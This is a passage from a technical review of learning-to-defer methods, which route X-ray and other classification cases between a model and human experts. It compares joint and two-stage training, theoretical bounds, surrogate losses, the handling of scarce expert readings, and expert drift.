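|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 92.92 | 93.34 | 0.42 |
| CIFAR-100 | 67.99 | 68.70 | 0.71 |
| SVHN | 96.30 | 96.47 | 0.17 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 45.81 | 46.62 | 0.81 |

The gains are consistent but small, and the standard deviations range from 0.06 to 0.24 points. Mao, Mohri and Zhong claim only that their loss matches the older one on data like these, where no rejector in the class is perfect. They expect its advantage to appear when the class contains a perfect one. In their experiment on that case, with artificial data and linear models, the new losses came close to 100 per cent accuracy and the older ones did not, which supports the theory. But the experiment tested joint losses, so the claim for two-stage training rests on the proof.

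Also, the new weights probably did not cause the gains in the table. Exactly one of the three experts is right on every image, so both losses give that expert a weight of 1 and the others 0. Both therefore reduce to ordinary cross-entropy for predicting which expert is right. The difference in accuracy must come from something else, possibly that the 2023 loss fixes the score of one option in advance, while the 2025 loss lets the network learn all three. A test where more than one expert can be right on the same image would separate the two weightings, but the guarantees for the 2025 loss no longer apply there.

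## What is lost by not training the classifier and the rule together

If the classifier is already Bayes-optimal, the hospital can freeze it, train the rejector afterwards, and reach the same deferral loss as with joint training. A Bayes-optimal classifier is the best one for every image, so it is also the best one for whichever images the rejector leaves to it. The loss is the same even if the rejector has to be very simple, as long as the classifier's hypothesis class contains a Bayes-optimal function and training finds it.

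The radiologist is still useful in this case, for example when the patient's records resolve an ambiguity in the image. Charusaie and colleagues point out that developers may not need the expert's record to train a very flexible classifier, but the system may still need to defer to the expert.

### How limited capacity creates a gap

A classifier with limited capacity can often improve on some images only by getting worse on others. Ordinary training makes this trade-off by minimising total errors, including those on images that the radiologist will end up reading.

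Suppose the hypothesis class contains two classifiers for the thousand X-rays in the running example. One is the hospital's current classifier. The other, which I will call complementary, is much worse on group B but better on group C.

| Group | Radiologist's errors | Present classifier's errors | Complementary classifier's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (500 images) | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| B (300 images) | 24 | 60 | 120 |
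| C (200 images) | 90 | 80 | 50 |
| All, without deferral | 164 | 165 | 195 |
| All, with the best rule | – | 129 | 99 |

Two-stage training selects the present classifier, which makes fewer errors alone, and the best deferral rule then reduces the total from 165 errors to 129. Joint training selects the complementary classifier and reduces the total to 99, with the radiologist reading the same 300 images. The 30 additional errors under two-stage training are all in group C, where the present classifier is less accurate than the complementary one. In exchange, it is more accurate on group B, but the system never uses that accuracy.

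In the slides for a 2022 conference talk, *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Human*, Charusaie, Mozannar and colleagues illustrate the effect with a handful of points in a plane. Two-stage training gets 86 per cent of the points right and joint training gets 100 per cent. For a perfect score, the expert must be right on every deferred point and the classifier on every other point. The classifier's errors on deferred points don't affect the score.

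### A worst-case bound

Charusaie and colleagues relate the gap to the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible a hypothesis class is. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs to which the class can assign two labels in every possible combination. A straight line can split three points in a plane in all eight ways, unless the points lie on one line, but it cannot split any four points in all sixteen ways. Linear classifiers therefore have a VC dimension of 3 with two input measurements and k + 1 with k measurements.

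Let d(H) be the VC dimension of the classifier's class and d(R) that of the rejector's. The gap Δ is the amount by which the error rate of two-stage training exceeds that of joint training, for the least favourable combination of cases and expert, but for the most favourable pair of classes with these dimensions. The analysis covers tasks with two labels and no fee, and supposes that both procedures find the exact minimum on unlimited data. Theorem 1 of Charusaie and colleagues states that

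$$\frac{1}{d(H)+1}\;\le\;\Delta\;\le\;\frac{d(R)}{d(H)}.$$

To see where the lower bound comes from, suppose two measurements place every X-ray at one of the four corners of a square, and opposite corners have the same label. A linear classifier can label any three corners correctly but never all four. Each corner holds about a quarter of the cases, and one is slightly rarer than the others. A classifier trained alone will get the rare corner wrong. If the radiologist also errs on that corner and nowhere else, no rejector can help, and the system is wrong on about 25 per cent of cases. Joint training instead finds a classifier that errs on a different corner and a rejector that defers that corner to the radiologist, so the system makes no mistakes. The gap is 1/4, which matches the formula for d(H) = 3. The rejector only has to tell the two corners apart, which is why the proof requires d(R)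 to be at least 2.

The theorem states the lower bound for every hypothesis class, but the bound does not hold for all of them. The proof requires being able to choose which of d(H) + 1 cases the classifier gets wrong. The definition of VC dimension does not guarantee this, but linear classifiers and classes like them allow it, so the bound holds for them. It fails for a class that can assign either label to each of d particular inputs but must label all others "no pneumonia". This class has VC dimension d, but improving the label on one input never worsens the label on another. Ordinary training therefore already finds the best available label for every input, and two-stage training loses nothing.

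The proof of the upper bound uses classifiers that can answer "pneumonia" on at most d(H) inputs and rejectors that can defer on at most d(R). By deferring, joint training frees at most d(R) of the classifier's positive answers to use elsewhere. The least common d(R) of any d(H) inputs make up at most a fraction d(R)/d(H) of those cases, so the gain from the freed answers is at most that fraction. Since Δ refers to the most favourable classes, the bound shows only that the gap is this small for some classes, and a hospital can't apply it to its own network.

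For a linear classifier with 20 measurements, d(H) is 21. If the rejector is linear and uses only two of those measurements, the lower and upper bounds are 1/22 and 3/21, or about 5 and 14 percentage points. If the rejector uses all 20, the upper bound is 21/21 = 1, which is uninformative because no gap between two error rates can exceed 1. This happens whenever the rejector is as flexible as the classifier, which is often the case when both use the same features. With d(H) = 1,000 and d(R) = 21, the bounds would be 0.1 and 2.1 percentage points.

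Charusaie and colleagues checked the trend on CIFAR-10 with a simulated expert who was perfect on five of the ten classes and guessed on the rest. They widened the classifier's layers and kept the rejector the same size. The advantage of joint training shrank as the classifier grew, as the theory suggests. However, the number of parameters is only a rough proxy for VC dimension. The two-stage system also compared the classifier's confidence with the expert's predicted accuracy, so poor probability estimates could account for part of joint training's advantage. Both methods had the expert's prediction for every training image, and two-stage training compares better when such predictions are scarce.

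### A test for whether retraining would help

Okati and colleagues give a condition under which a model trained to handle every case is no longer the best model once the system defers. Write θ for the model's parameters and ℓ for its training loss. The model could do better if the average gradient over the deferred cases is not zero:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,\mathbf{1}\{r(x)=1\}\;\nabla_\theta\,\ell(h_\theta(x),y)\,\big]\;\neq\;0.$$

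At the end of ordinary training, the average gradient over all cases is zero, because no small change of θ lowers the total loss. If the deferred cases contribute a nonzero gradient, the remaining cases must contribute its exact opposite. Some small change of θ would then lower the loss on the cases that the model still handles, and the increase it causes on the deferred cases would not count.

For example, suppose a model must output the same number for every case, and the loss is the squared error. The true value is 0 for half of the cases and 1 for the other half, so ordinary training gives 0.5. If an expert takes all the cases with value 1, the model should output 0 instead, which is correct for every case it keeps.

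A limited model will almost always meet the condition, which fails only if the gradients of the deferred cases cancel exactly. In a model flexible enough to reach the lowest possible loss on each input separately, the gradient is zero on every input, so freezing it loses nothing, as in the earlier case. Okati and colleagues prove a similar result for any model, however it was trained. If the average gradient over the cases it keeps is not zero, other parameters would do better. A hospital with access to its classifier's parameters could estimate this gradient. The estimate would show whether retraining can lower the training loss, but not by how much or whether it would reduce the number of wrong labels.

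Okati and colleagues measured the effect in an artificial regression task with 72 data points. The input x ranges from −3 to 3, and the true value follows an S-shaped curve that is gentle on two quarters of the range and steep on the other two. The model is also an S-shaped curve, but it has only one steepness parameter, so it cannot fit both the gentle and the steep quarters. The simulated experts are less accurate where the curve is gentle, so it is best to fit the model to the gentle quarters and leave the steep ones to the experts.

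| Model | Deferral rule | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Trained for every case | None | 0.0053 |
| Trained for every case | Best rule for this model | 0.0020 |
| Retrained for deferral | Best rule for the retrained model | 0.0009 |
| Retrained for deferral | Best rule for the original model | 0.0031 |

Adding a rule to the frozen model brings three quarters of the total improvement (0.0033 out of 0.0044), but retraining more than halves the remaining error. The task favours retraining because a model with one parameter cannot fit all the data well, and the experts are strong on exactly the inputs that a retrained model would leave to them.

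The last row pairs the retrained model with the rule that suited the original model, and the error is higher than without retraining. The retrained model makes large errors on the cases it is supposed to defer, and the old rule fails to defer some of them.

The complementary classifier for the X-rays has the same weakness. Without a radiologist it makes 195 errors, 30 more than the present classifier. If the radiologist has time for only 100 images from group B, there are 163 errors with the complementary classifier and 153 with the present one. The complementary classifier is the better choice only when the radiologist can read more than 150 images. The benefit of joint training therefore depends on how closely the division of work in practice matches the one in training.

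### Alternating between the classifier and the rule

Okati and colleagues also propose a method that falls between two-stage and joint training. It goes through the following steps:

1. Train the model on all cases, as if there were no expert.
2. On each labelled training case, subtract the human's loss from the model's loss, and set aside the cases where the difference is largest, up to the workload limit. Cases on which the model does better than the human always stay with the model.
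3. Continue training the model on the cases that stay.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several times.
5. Freeze the model and train a second network to predict, from the input alone, which cases to defer.

The last step is necessary because the comparison in step 2 uses the true label and the human's prediction, and neither is available for a new case. In the X-ray example, the method starts from the present classifier and sets group B aside. On groups A and C, the complementary classifier makes 75 errors and the present one makes 105. Further training therefore leads to the complementary classifier, and the system reaches 99 errors.

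Okati and colleagues prove that the loss falls with every round if the gradient descent steps are small enough. (The inequality in their Proposition 6 is reversed, but the proof is clear.) The method adds little computation because it only has to sort each batch of training cases. However, it can stop at a local minimum. In the example with four corners, the first classifier and the radiologist are both wrong on the rare corner and both right on the others. If the method compared them by counting errors, it would find no case worth deferring, continue to train on all four corners, and never find the perfect solution.

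The final rule can also fail to match the division of cases that the model was trained for. Okati and colleagues fit the rule on the same cases as the model, which is risky if the model has memorised them. They note that at high deferral rates the results depend on how well the second network reproduces the division.

They tested the alternating method on 24,783 tweets that crowd workers had labelled as hate speech, offensive or neither, and on 10,000 galaxy images from the Galaxy Zoo project, which volunteers had sorted into two types. One baseline froze a model trained on all cases and then learned a rule for it, so comparing the two isolates the effect of retraining. The alternating method had a lower test error than this baseline and three others at most workload limits. Both datasets have several human labels per case, and the most common label served as the truth, so a typical annotator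 was bound to be right on most cases. On the tweets, the learned rule sent nearly every case to humans when the limit allowed it.

The method did much worse when Mozannar and colleagues ran it with only one human prediction per case. In their benchmark of twelve tasks, a two-stage system that compares the classifier's confidence with the human's predicted accuracy outperformed it on ten, tied on one and did worse on one. Mozannar and colleagues attribute this to the method not having information about how often annotators disagree on each case. A hospital with one reading per X-ray would also lack that information.

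### Fixed and joint training with volunteers and pathologists

*Learning to Complement Humans* (Wilder, Horvitz and Kamar, 2020) compared fixed and joint versions of the same systems, using predictions from real people. In one task, volunteers sorted galaxies from Galaxy Zoo into five classes, with 10,000 images for training and 4,000 for testing. In the other, pathologists looked for the spread of breast cancer in 127 images of lymph node tissue. The pathologists worked under realistic time pressure, and an expert with unlimited time provided the true diagnosis.

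One of their designs estimates the value of asking a human, using three networks that predict the true label, the human's answer, and the true label given the human's answer. The system consults the human when the expected gain exceeds a fixed cost. This is slightly broader than deferral, because the system can combine the human's answer with its own prediction instead of just accepting it. The fixed version trains and calibrates each network separately. The joint version trains all three together to minimise the loss of the whole system, replacing the yes-or-no decision to ask with a smooth one during training.

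The table shows how much joint training reduced the total loss, which counts both errors and the cost of asking. The average and range are over costs between 0 and 0.2.

| Task | Network | Average reduction | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Galaxies | One layer | 38.9% | 21.8% to 73.3% |
| Galaxies | Two layers, 50 units | 9.0% | 2.1% to 14.0% |
| Galaxies | Two layers, 100 units | 8.9% | −1.1% to 13.5% |
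| Lymph nodes | One layer | 4.5% | −3.1% to 10.4% |
| Lymph nodes | Two layers, 20 units | 1.8% | 0.3% to 2.7% |
| Lymph nodes | Two layers, 50 units | 0.0% | 0.0% to 2.3% |

The gain shrinks as the networks grow, as expected from the capacity argument, and nearly disappears with 50 units on the lymph node images. The figures are reductions in a loss that is already fairly small, so a 9 per cent reduction is worth much less than nine points of accuracy. The negative figures mean that the fixed version was slightly better at some costs, although Wilder and colleagues write that joint training always did at least as well.

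A simpler design, in which one network predicts the label and another decides whether to ask, fits the pattern less well. On the lymph node images, joint training reduced the loss by up to 20 per cent with one layer and up to 15 per cent with two layers of 20 units, but made no difference with 50 units. On the galaxies, however, the reduction was 10 to 15 per cent with one layer and 29 per cent with two, so the benefit evidently depends on more than network size.

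Weighting errors unequally also increased the benefit of joint training. When Wilder and colleagues counted a missed cancer as twice as bad as a false alarm, joint training of the two-layer systems reduced the loss by up to 10 per cent in the simpler design and 4.8 per cent in the other, where joint and two-stage training had previously tied. An overall error count treats all mistakes alike, so training a model to minimize it does even less to improve the model on the cases that matter to the system. A two-stage system might also get part of this gain if its first stage used the unequal weights.

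Joint training shifted the model's errors in the expected direction. On the lymph node task, more than 68 per cent of the pathologists' mistakes fell in a region that held only 10 per cent of the images. The fixed model was wrong on 29 per cent of the images in this region and the joint model on none, but the joint model made more errors in a region where the pathologists were almost perfect. The net reduction in loss was 2 per cent. The difficult region held about 13 of the 127 images, so the improvement there amounts to about four images. Some of the differences between the value-of-asking systems were not statistically significant on this task, but all were on the galaxy task.

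### When joint training misses the joint optimum

The theoretical comparison assumes that joint training finds the best pair of classifier and rejector. In practice joint training minimises a surrogate loss, and its result can be worse than a two-stage method's. Mozannar and colleagues tested this on artificial data for which a linear classifier and a linear rejector can together make no errors. The joint loss of Mozannar and Sontag gave 89.1 per cent accuracy. The one-versus-all loss of Verma and Nalisnick gave 91.8 per cent, as did a two-stage method that compares the classifier's confidence with predicted human accuracy.

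Because Mozannar and Sontag's loss has separate terms for the true label and "defer", it penalises the classifier for not fitting an image even when the system defers that image to a radiologist who reads it correctly. Capacity that joint training is supposed to free up therefore stays partly tied to deferred cases. Mozannar and colleagues propose a loss that puts both terms inside one logarithm:

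$$-2\log\big(p_y(x)+\mathbf{1}\{m=y\}\,p_{\text{defer}}(x)\big).$$

When the radiologist is right about an image, the loss is low if either output is high, so the classifier does not have to fit that image. This loss is realizable-consistent for classes that allow scaling, and it reached 97.9 per cent on the artificial data. It is not convex, so gradient descent can in principle get stuck.

The new loss can leave the classifier poor on deferred images, so Mozannar and colleagues mix in some ordinary cross-entropy on all images. They choose the proportion on validation data, which gives up the guarantee but helps when training data are limited. When the deferral part has a small weight, the system behaves much like an ordinary classifier with a confidence cut-off, and the classifier adapts more to the human as that weight increases.

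The gains were much smaller on data with real human predictions. The table gives test accuracies in per cent. The two chest X-ray tasks used a network pretrained on images without human predictions, and the ImageNet-16H tasks used photographs with increasing amounts of noise.

| Task | Two-stage comparison | Mozannar and Sontag's joint loss | Newer joint loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, collapsed lung | 97.8 | 96.3 | 97.6 |
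| Chest X-rays, airspace opacity | 90.5 | 90.8 | 91.3 |
| Hate speech | 92.1 | 91.3 | 92.4 |
| CIFAR-10H | 96.8 | 96.0 | 96.9 |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 67.7 | 66.8 | 67.0 |
| ImageNet-16H, noise 80 | 90.8 | 90.8 | 91.2 |
| ImageNet-16H, noise 95 | 86.8 | 87.2 | 86.5 |
| ImageNet-16H, noise 110 | 79.2 | 79.1 | 80.2 |
| ImageNet-16H, noise 125 | 74.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

The newer joint loss beats the two-stage comparison on six of the nine tasks and averages 0.3 points higher across all nine. The older joint loss does worse than the two-stage comparison on six. Many of these differences could be due to chance, because ImageNet-16H has about 1,200 images, so each test set holds about 240 and a single image changes the score by 0.4 points. Mozannar and colleagues recommend trying the two-stage comparison first.

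It did fail badly on one task, a version of CIFAR-10 with a small network and a simulated expert who is perfect on five classes and guesses on the others. It reached 62.1 per cent, compared with 79.5 for the newer joint loss. But a plain confidence cut-off, which also leaves an ordinarily trained classifier unchanged, reached 74.7 per cent. Most of the shortfall must therefore come from comparing the two accuracy estimates rather than from freezing the classifier. The CIFAR-10 experiment of Charusaie and colleagues used the same kind of expert and comparison, so the gap they measured may have a similar cause.

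Joint training can also make a system less accurate than a classifier with no experts. Montreuil and colleagues trained joint systems to predict forest cover type from terrain data, with five existing models as experts. An ordinary classifier alone was 92.9 per cent accurate. Systems trained with five joint losses that treat experts as extra outputs were between 87.7 and 90.8 per cent accurate. The paper's own loss, which uses separate outputs, reached 93.4 per cent.

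### Shared features, schedules and the choice of loss

In another experiment, Montreuil and colleagues varied the training schedule but kept the same loss. They used Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures in ten classes, and eight simulated specialists. Each specialist was right 90 per cent of the time on two to four classes and 10 per cent of the time on the rest. To form pools of 16 and 32 experts, they duplicated the original eight, which adds options but no information. The table gives system accuracy in per cent, averaged over four training runs.

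| Training | 8 experts | 16 experts | 32 experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| New loss, joint, one shared network | 95.93 | 95.85 | 95.85 |
| New loss, joint, separate networks | 95.46 | 95.48 | 95.57 |
| New loss, two-stage, separate networks | 95.51 | 95.46 | 95.50 |
| Older two-stage loss, same frozen classifier | 90.36 | 91.07 | 91.18 |
| Mozannar and Sontag's joint loss, one shared network | 93.33 | 92.75 | 92.89 |
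| Frozen classifier alone | 91.34 | 91.21 | 91.21 |

With separate networks, joint and two-stage training differ by less than 0.1 points. Joint training with a shared network does 0.3 to 0.5 points better than joint training with separate ones. The choice of loss matters far more. With the same frozen classifier, the older two-stage loss, a predictor-rejector loss from Mao and colleagues, does 4.3 to 5.2 points worse than the new one, and slightly worse than not deferring. Two-stage training with the new loss also beats joint training with Mozannar and Sontag's loss by about two points or more.

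Joint and two-stage training with separate networks nearly tie because the loss is the sum of an ordinary cross-entropy for the labels and a separate term for each expert's accuracy. If the networks share no parameters, minimising the sum is the same as minimising each part alone, so the order of training matters only through chance and the choice of stopping point. Joint training with this loss never encourages the classifier to neglect images that the experts handle well, so the comparison does not test the capacity gap that Charusaie and colleagues analyse.

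The small gain from sharing has a different source too. With eight experts, the classifier in the shared network was right on 92.0 per cent of images by itself, compared with 91.3 per cent for the frozen one, so it did not lose accuracy in order to work better with the experts. Learning to predict the experts' accuracy may have improved the features that both tasks use. Size could also play a part, because Montreuil and colleagues made the two separate networks narrower than the shared one to keep the total number of parameters equal. A hospital that already has a full-sized classifier would not have that disadvantage.

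All methods used the same training settings, so the older two-stage loss might do better with settings tuned for it. The simulated specialists are also unusually easy to learn, because their accuracy depends only on the class of the picture. A radiologist's mistakes are likely to follow less obvious patterns, and a rejector with its own network would have to learn those patterns from the hospital's limited supply of readings, without features learned from the labels.

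## How many human predictions are needed, and when they go out of date

A hospital usually has many more X-rays with true labels than X-rays read by a particular radiologist. True labels can come from laboratory tests or a majority vote among many annotators. The radiologist who will take the deferred cases has to provide their own readings, and Charusaie and colleagues call it unrealistic to expect one expert to label a whole dataset. When a new radiologist joins, the hospital has none of that person's readings.

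Two-stage training has an advantage when many images have true labels but few have a radiologist's reading. The classifier can learn from every labelled image, and only the rejector needs the readings. Joint training in its basic form minimises a loss that includes the radiologist's answer on each image, so it can use only the images that have both a label and a reading.

### Error bounds when readings are scarce

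Charusaie and colleagues compare the two procedures in their Proposition 1 using Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of functions can fit random labels. Each of n images gets a label of +1 or −1 by coin toss, and the function in the class that agrees best with these labels is scored from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect agreement). The Rademacher complexity ℜₙ is the average score over many rounds of tosses. If it is high, the class can fit almost anything, so a good fit to the sample is weak evidence about new cases. ℜₙ typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

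Let n_l be the number of images with both a true label and a reading, n_u the number with only a true label, and p the radiologist's error rate. H and R are the hypothesis classes of the classifier and the rejector. With probability at least 1 − δ, the deferral loss of two-stage training exceeds that of the best possible pair by at most

$$\mathfrak R_{n_u}(H)+2\,\mathfrak R_{n_l}(R)+2\min\{p,\,\mathfrak R_{n_l p/2}(R)\}+C\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{\min(n_l,n_u)}}+p\,e^{-n_l p^2/2},$$

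where C is a constant. For joint training the bound is

$$\mathfrak R_{n_l}(H)+2\,\mathfrak R_{n_l}(R)+2\,\mathfrak R_{n_l p/2}(R)+C\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{n_l}}+p\,e^{-n_l p/2}.$$

The important difference is in the first term, which covers the classifier and depends on the plentiful true labels in two-stage training but on the scarce readings in joint training. The second term covers the rejector and is the same in both. The third covers the rejector only on images that the radiologist got wrong, of which the sample contains about n_l p. The fourth allows for the sample as a whole being unrepresentative, and the last allows for it containing unusually few images that the radiologist got wrong. Of these two bounds, only the two-stage one has the cap at p and the square in the last exponent, but these are not an advantage of two-stage training, because the paper's later bound for a joint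 surrogate loss has both.

Suppose a linear classifier uses 20 measurements, a linear rejector uses two, and there are 100,000 true labels and 1,000 readings. A standard formula based on the VC dimension gives a classifier term of about 0.45 for joint training and 0.06 for two-stage training. With p = 0.164, as in the running example, the rejector's two terms add about 0.73 to each bound if both bounds have the cap. Both totals are too large to be useful guarantees, but the calculation shows that extra true labels reduce only the classifier's term.

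The proposition assumes that the classifier's hypothesis class contains the Bayes-optimal classifier, so freezing the classifier does not hurt performance. The proposition therefore does not show how the benefit of extra labels compares with the capacity gap. Both procedures also need on the order of log(1/ε)/ε² expert-labelled images to bring the bound down to ε.

Small differences require many readings because the hospital has to measure the radiologist's error rate more precisely to detect them. If the hospital already knows its classifier's error rates, it only has to find out whether the radiologist's error rate in each group is higher or lower. In group B the two rates are 12 points apart, and 50 readings are enough because they measure the radiologist's rate with a standard error of about 4 points. In group C the rates are 5 points apart, and getting the standard error down to 2.5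 points takes about 400 readings. Halving the difference quadruples the number of readings needed, although it also halves the harm from a wrong decision.

Charusaie and colleagues tested the effect of scarce expert answers on CIFAR-10, with the same simulated expert as in their capacity experiment. They hid the expert's answers for a varying share of the training images and repeated each setting ten times. The two-stage classifier trained on every image, while the joint system trained only on those with an expert answer. Two-stage training was more accurate when fewer than half of the images had an answer, even though it used the confidence comparison that did badly with this kind of expert when every image had one.

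A joint system can also use the images without expert answers through a warm start. The network first learned to predict labels from these images, then continued training with the joint loss on the rest. This worked better than plain joint training, but it still did worse than two-stage training when expert answers were scarce.

### Choosing which cases the expert reads

The hospital may need fewer readings if it chooses the images instead of sampling them at random. Charusaie and colleagues propose an algorithm for this called Disagreement on Disagreements. It looks for images on which candidate models disagree about whether the expert will disagree with the true label. It starts with a class D of functions that might predict the radiologist's errors from the image, and proceeds as follows:

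1. Draw images at random until there are k on which the functions still under consideration disagree.
2. Obtain the radiologist's reading and the true label for those k images only.
3. Discard every function that made a wrong prediction on any of them.
4. Repeat steps 1 to 3 a set number of times.
5. Collect a large set of images with true labels but no readings, and use a remaining function to fill in where the radiologist would be wrong. Then choose a classifier and rejector that together make no errors on this set.

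For example, a radiologist may be wrong on exactly those images whose blur exceeds an unknown cut-off. Each reading of an image in the middle of the uncertain range halves that range, so ten readings narrow it to about a thousandth of its original width. In general, each round roughly halves the share of images on which the remaining functions disagree, so reaching an error of ε takes on the order of log(1/ε) rounds. The number of images per round hardly depends on ε, so the total number of readings falls from order 1/ε² to order log(1/ε), ignoring smaller factors. The number of true labels does not fall, because the last step still needs about 1/ε² of them.

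Part of this saving comes from the assumptions. If some function in a class makes no errors, even random sampling needs only about 1/ε labels, a fact the paper itself uses for the classifier. With ε = 0.01 and constants ignored, it is therefore fairer to compare 5 readings with 100 than with 10,000.

The assumptions are strict, because some classifier and rejector in their classes must together make no errors, and some function in D must predict all of the radiologist's errors. Neither is true in the running example, where the radiologist errs on 8 per cent of group B with no pattern that the rejector can detect. One such error can make the algorithm discard the best function, and several can leave it with no functions. In tests on artificial data, Charusaie and colleagues found that the algorithm needed fewer human labels than two-stage or joint training, but they designed the data so that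 a simple cut-off separated the human's right and wrong answers. They expect that the approach can extend to cases without a perfect solution.

An alternative algorithm in the same paper requests the radiologist's readings of images on which the remaining rejectors disagree. If the classifier and the radiologist are both right about an image, a rejector that keeps it and one that defers it can both be perfect, so the algorithm may keep requesting readings of that image forever. Modelling the radiologist's errors directly avoids this problem and makes the choice of readings independent of the classifier, so the readings remain useful if the hospital later replaces the classifier.

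In *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral*, DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues (2025) developed an active method for two-stage training, in which the frozen classifier counts as one of the experts. For each labelled case, the algorithm picks one expert at random and asks for that expert's answer with a probability equal to the largest difference between the losses that any two remaining rejectors have for that expert on that case. It therefore rarely asks when the remaining rejectors nearly agree. The algorithm weights each answer by one over its chance of being requested, which keeps the estimated loss unbiased.

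On ten datasets with one simulated specialist per class, this method was about as accurate as training on every expert's answers. It used 35 to 40 per cent of the answers on datasets with two experts, and less than 30 per cent on those with more. Much of the reduction comes from asking at most one expert per case, which limits the share to 50 per cent with two experts and to 4 per cent with 26. With two experts, asking no expert in some cases cut the remaining queries by 20 to 30 per cent.

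DeSalvo and colleagues prove that the number of queries grows only with the square root, or even the logarithm, of the number of cases if the best rejector's surrogate loss is close to zero. But they use the accuracy-weighted loss of Mao and colleagues, which cannot be close to zero on a case that two decision-makers both get right. In the running example, two decision-makers are both right on 731 of the thousand images, so the bound on the number of queries grows in proportion to the number of cases.

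### Inferring the missing readings

Another approach is to predict what the expert would have answered on the remaining images. Mozannar and Sontag proposed an early version, which trains a model on the available expert answers to predict where the expert errs and uses its output to fill in the missing answers. Hemmer, Thede and colleagues (2023) expanded this into three steps in *Learning to Defer with Limited Expert Predictions*. They first train a network on all the true labels and keep its internal representation of each image. They then train a second model on these representations to predict whether the expert is right, using both the few images with expert answers and the many without. Finally, they give each remaining image an artificial expert answer, using the true label if the model predicts that the expert is right and a random wrong label otherwise.

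In the second step, the model also learns from its own confident predictions. If it is confident about a slightly altered version of an image that the expert has not read, it is trained to make the same prediction for a heavily altered version. Hemmer and colleagues scored how well the predictions matched a simulated expert on CIFAR-100. With 40 expert answers, the method scored 79.7 with the pretrained representation and 68.8 without it. A support vector machine, a simpler model, scored 74.5 on the same representation. With 5,000 answers, the support vector machine scored 89.2 and the more elaborate method 87.0, so the elaborate method is worthwhile mainly when answers are very scarce. A hospital with a frozen classifier already has a representation of this kind.

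Hemmer and colleagues report that six expert predictions per class were enough for every deferral algorithm they tested to beat both the classifier and the radiologist working alone. With that many, the algorithms reached on average 98.96 per cent of the accuracy they achieved with a complete set of expert predictions. This percentage understates the loss, because the classifier alone is already 83.5 per cent accurate. The optimal rule for the thousand X-rays is 87.1 per cent accurate, and 98.96 per cent of that is 86.2, so the system would lose about a quarter of the improvement from deferral.

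Turning predictions into definite answers can also distort the rule. In the running example, the radiologist is right more than half the time in every group, including group C at 55 per cent, so a model that could only distinguish the groups would predict "right" for every missing reading. A system jointly trained on these artificial answers would defer almost every image and make 164 errors instead of 129. With threshold correction, the hospital can avoid this by using the model's estimated probability directly in the comparison.

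Nguyen, Do and Carneiro (2025), in *Probabilistic Learning to Defer*, keep the uncertainty by treating each missing answer as a hidden variable. They use expectation-maximisation, which alternates between estimating a probability for each possible missing answer and each choice of decision-maker, and retraining the models on these probabilities. Their method can also limit the share of cases that goes to each expert. It is compatible with two-stage training because the classifier can be trained separately and then treated as another fixed expert. They tested the method on simulated experts and on real medical annotations, after removing some of the annotations at random.

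If many experts share the work, learning about one can help the system model another. Ramgolam, Carneiro and Chen (2025), in *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations*, train a network to summarise an expert from a few example answers. The summary helps generate artificial answers for training, and later lets the system adapt to a new expert without retraining. On three datasets, systems trained on the artificial answers quickly approached the accuracy of a system with full information about the experts.

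*No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) avoids training a deferral rule. It applies conformal prediction to an existing classifier to give each case a set of plausible labels that contains the true one with a chosen probability. The case then goes to the expert who is best at telling those labels apart. On CIFAR-10H, a version of CIFAR-10 with human labels, this method used 1,500 expert labels. A learned system based on Verma and Nalisnick's loss needed 11,400 to 17,700 to beat it reliably when the network was pretrained, and 17,200 to 25,900 when it was not. With abundant expert labels, the learned system was slightly more accurate.

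### When an existing system chose the readings

In *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making*, Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues (2022) object that learning to defer requires human predictions that organisations do not have. Their example is online fraud detection, where analysts review perhaps 5 per cent of purchases and could not review every purchase in a training set. Modelling several analysts takes even more reviewing, because if all n members of a team review the same cases, the team's capacity falls by a factor of n.

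They also doubt that inferred answers can solve the problem, because the available reviews are not a random sample. Analysts see the purchases the model is least confident about. The same happens in a hospital that already uses a confidence cut-off. If only group C goes to the radiologist, the hospital's records show the radiologist's 45 per cent error rate on that group and contain nothing about group B. A model that extends this rate to the other groups would leave every image with the classifier, resulting in 165 errors instead of 129. Nguyen and colleagues, among others, test their methods by removing answers at random, which does not reproduce this difficulty.

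Leitão and colleagues suggest training the classifier first and the deferral rule afterwards, which would remove the need for a human prediction on every case. The classifier could also still advise analysts on deferred purchases, which a classifier that specialises in the other purchases cannot do. But two-stage training alone does not correct the selection of readings, so the hospital also needs readings of some images that the current rule would keep. Readings of fifty randomly chosen images from group B would be enough to show that the radiologist does much better there than in group C.

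True labels can also be missing selectively. If a shop declines a purchase, it never finds out whether the purchase was fraudulent. A classifier trained only on accepted purchases therefore lacks labels for the declined ones, and extra reviews by analysts do not supply them unless they establish whether those purchases were fraudulent.

### Experts whose accuracy changes during the day

A radiologist's readings reflect their accuracy at the time, which can change within hours. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. They correctly identified 82.7 per cent of healthy cases in the early morning and 71.7 per cent in the late morning. In CIFAR-10H, the accuracy of 18 of the 2,571 annotators fell by more than ten percentage points between the first and second halves of a session.

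Mou and colleagues let only the rejector, not the classifier, depend on time, because the correct label of an image does not depend on how tired the expert is. The best rule is still to compare the classifier with the expert, using the expert's current accuracy, so drift matters only if it changes which of the two is more accurate. If the radiologist's error rate in group B rose from 8 to 19 per cent, the group should still go to the radiologist, because the classifier's error rate is 20 per cent.

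One version of their method has a separate "defer" output for each position in a work session, such as the tenth image. The other uses a recurrent network, which carries information forward from one case to the next. This network also receives an input showing whether the expert was right on the latest case for which that is known. In training, it is known for every case. In use, it is known only for deferred cases, so the input stays the same after any other case.

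The main test paired CIFAR-10 images with simulated experts whose accuracy followed that of three real annotators over 50 steps. The table gives system accuracy in per cent.

| Expert's pattern | Rule that ignores time | Output for each step | Recurrent network | Recurrent network without feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly perfect, then a sharp decline | 90.4 | 93.8 | 93.7 | 93.3 |
| Temporary lapse | 91.5 | 93.5 | 93.7 | 93.6 |
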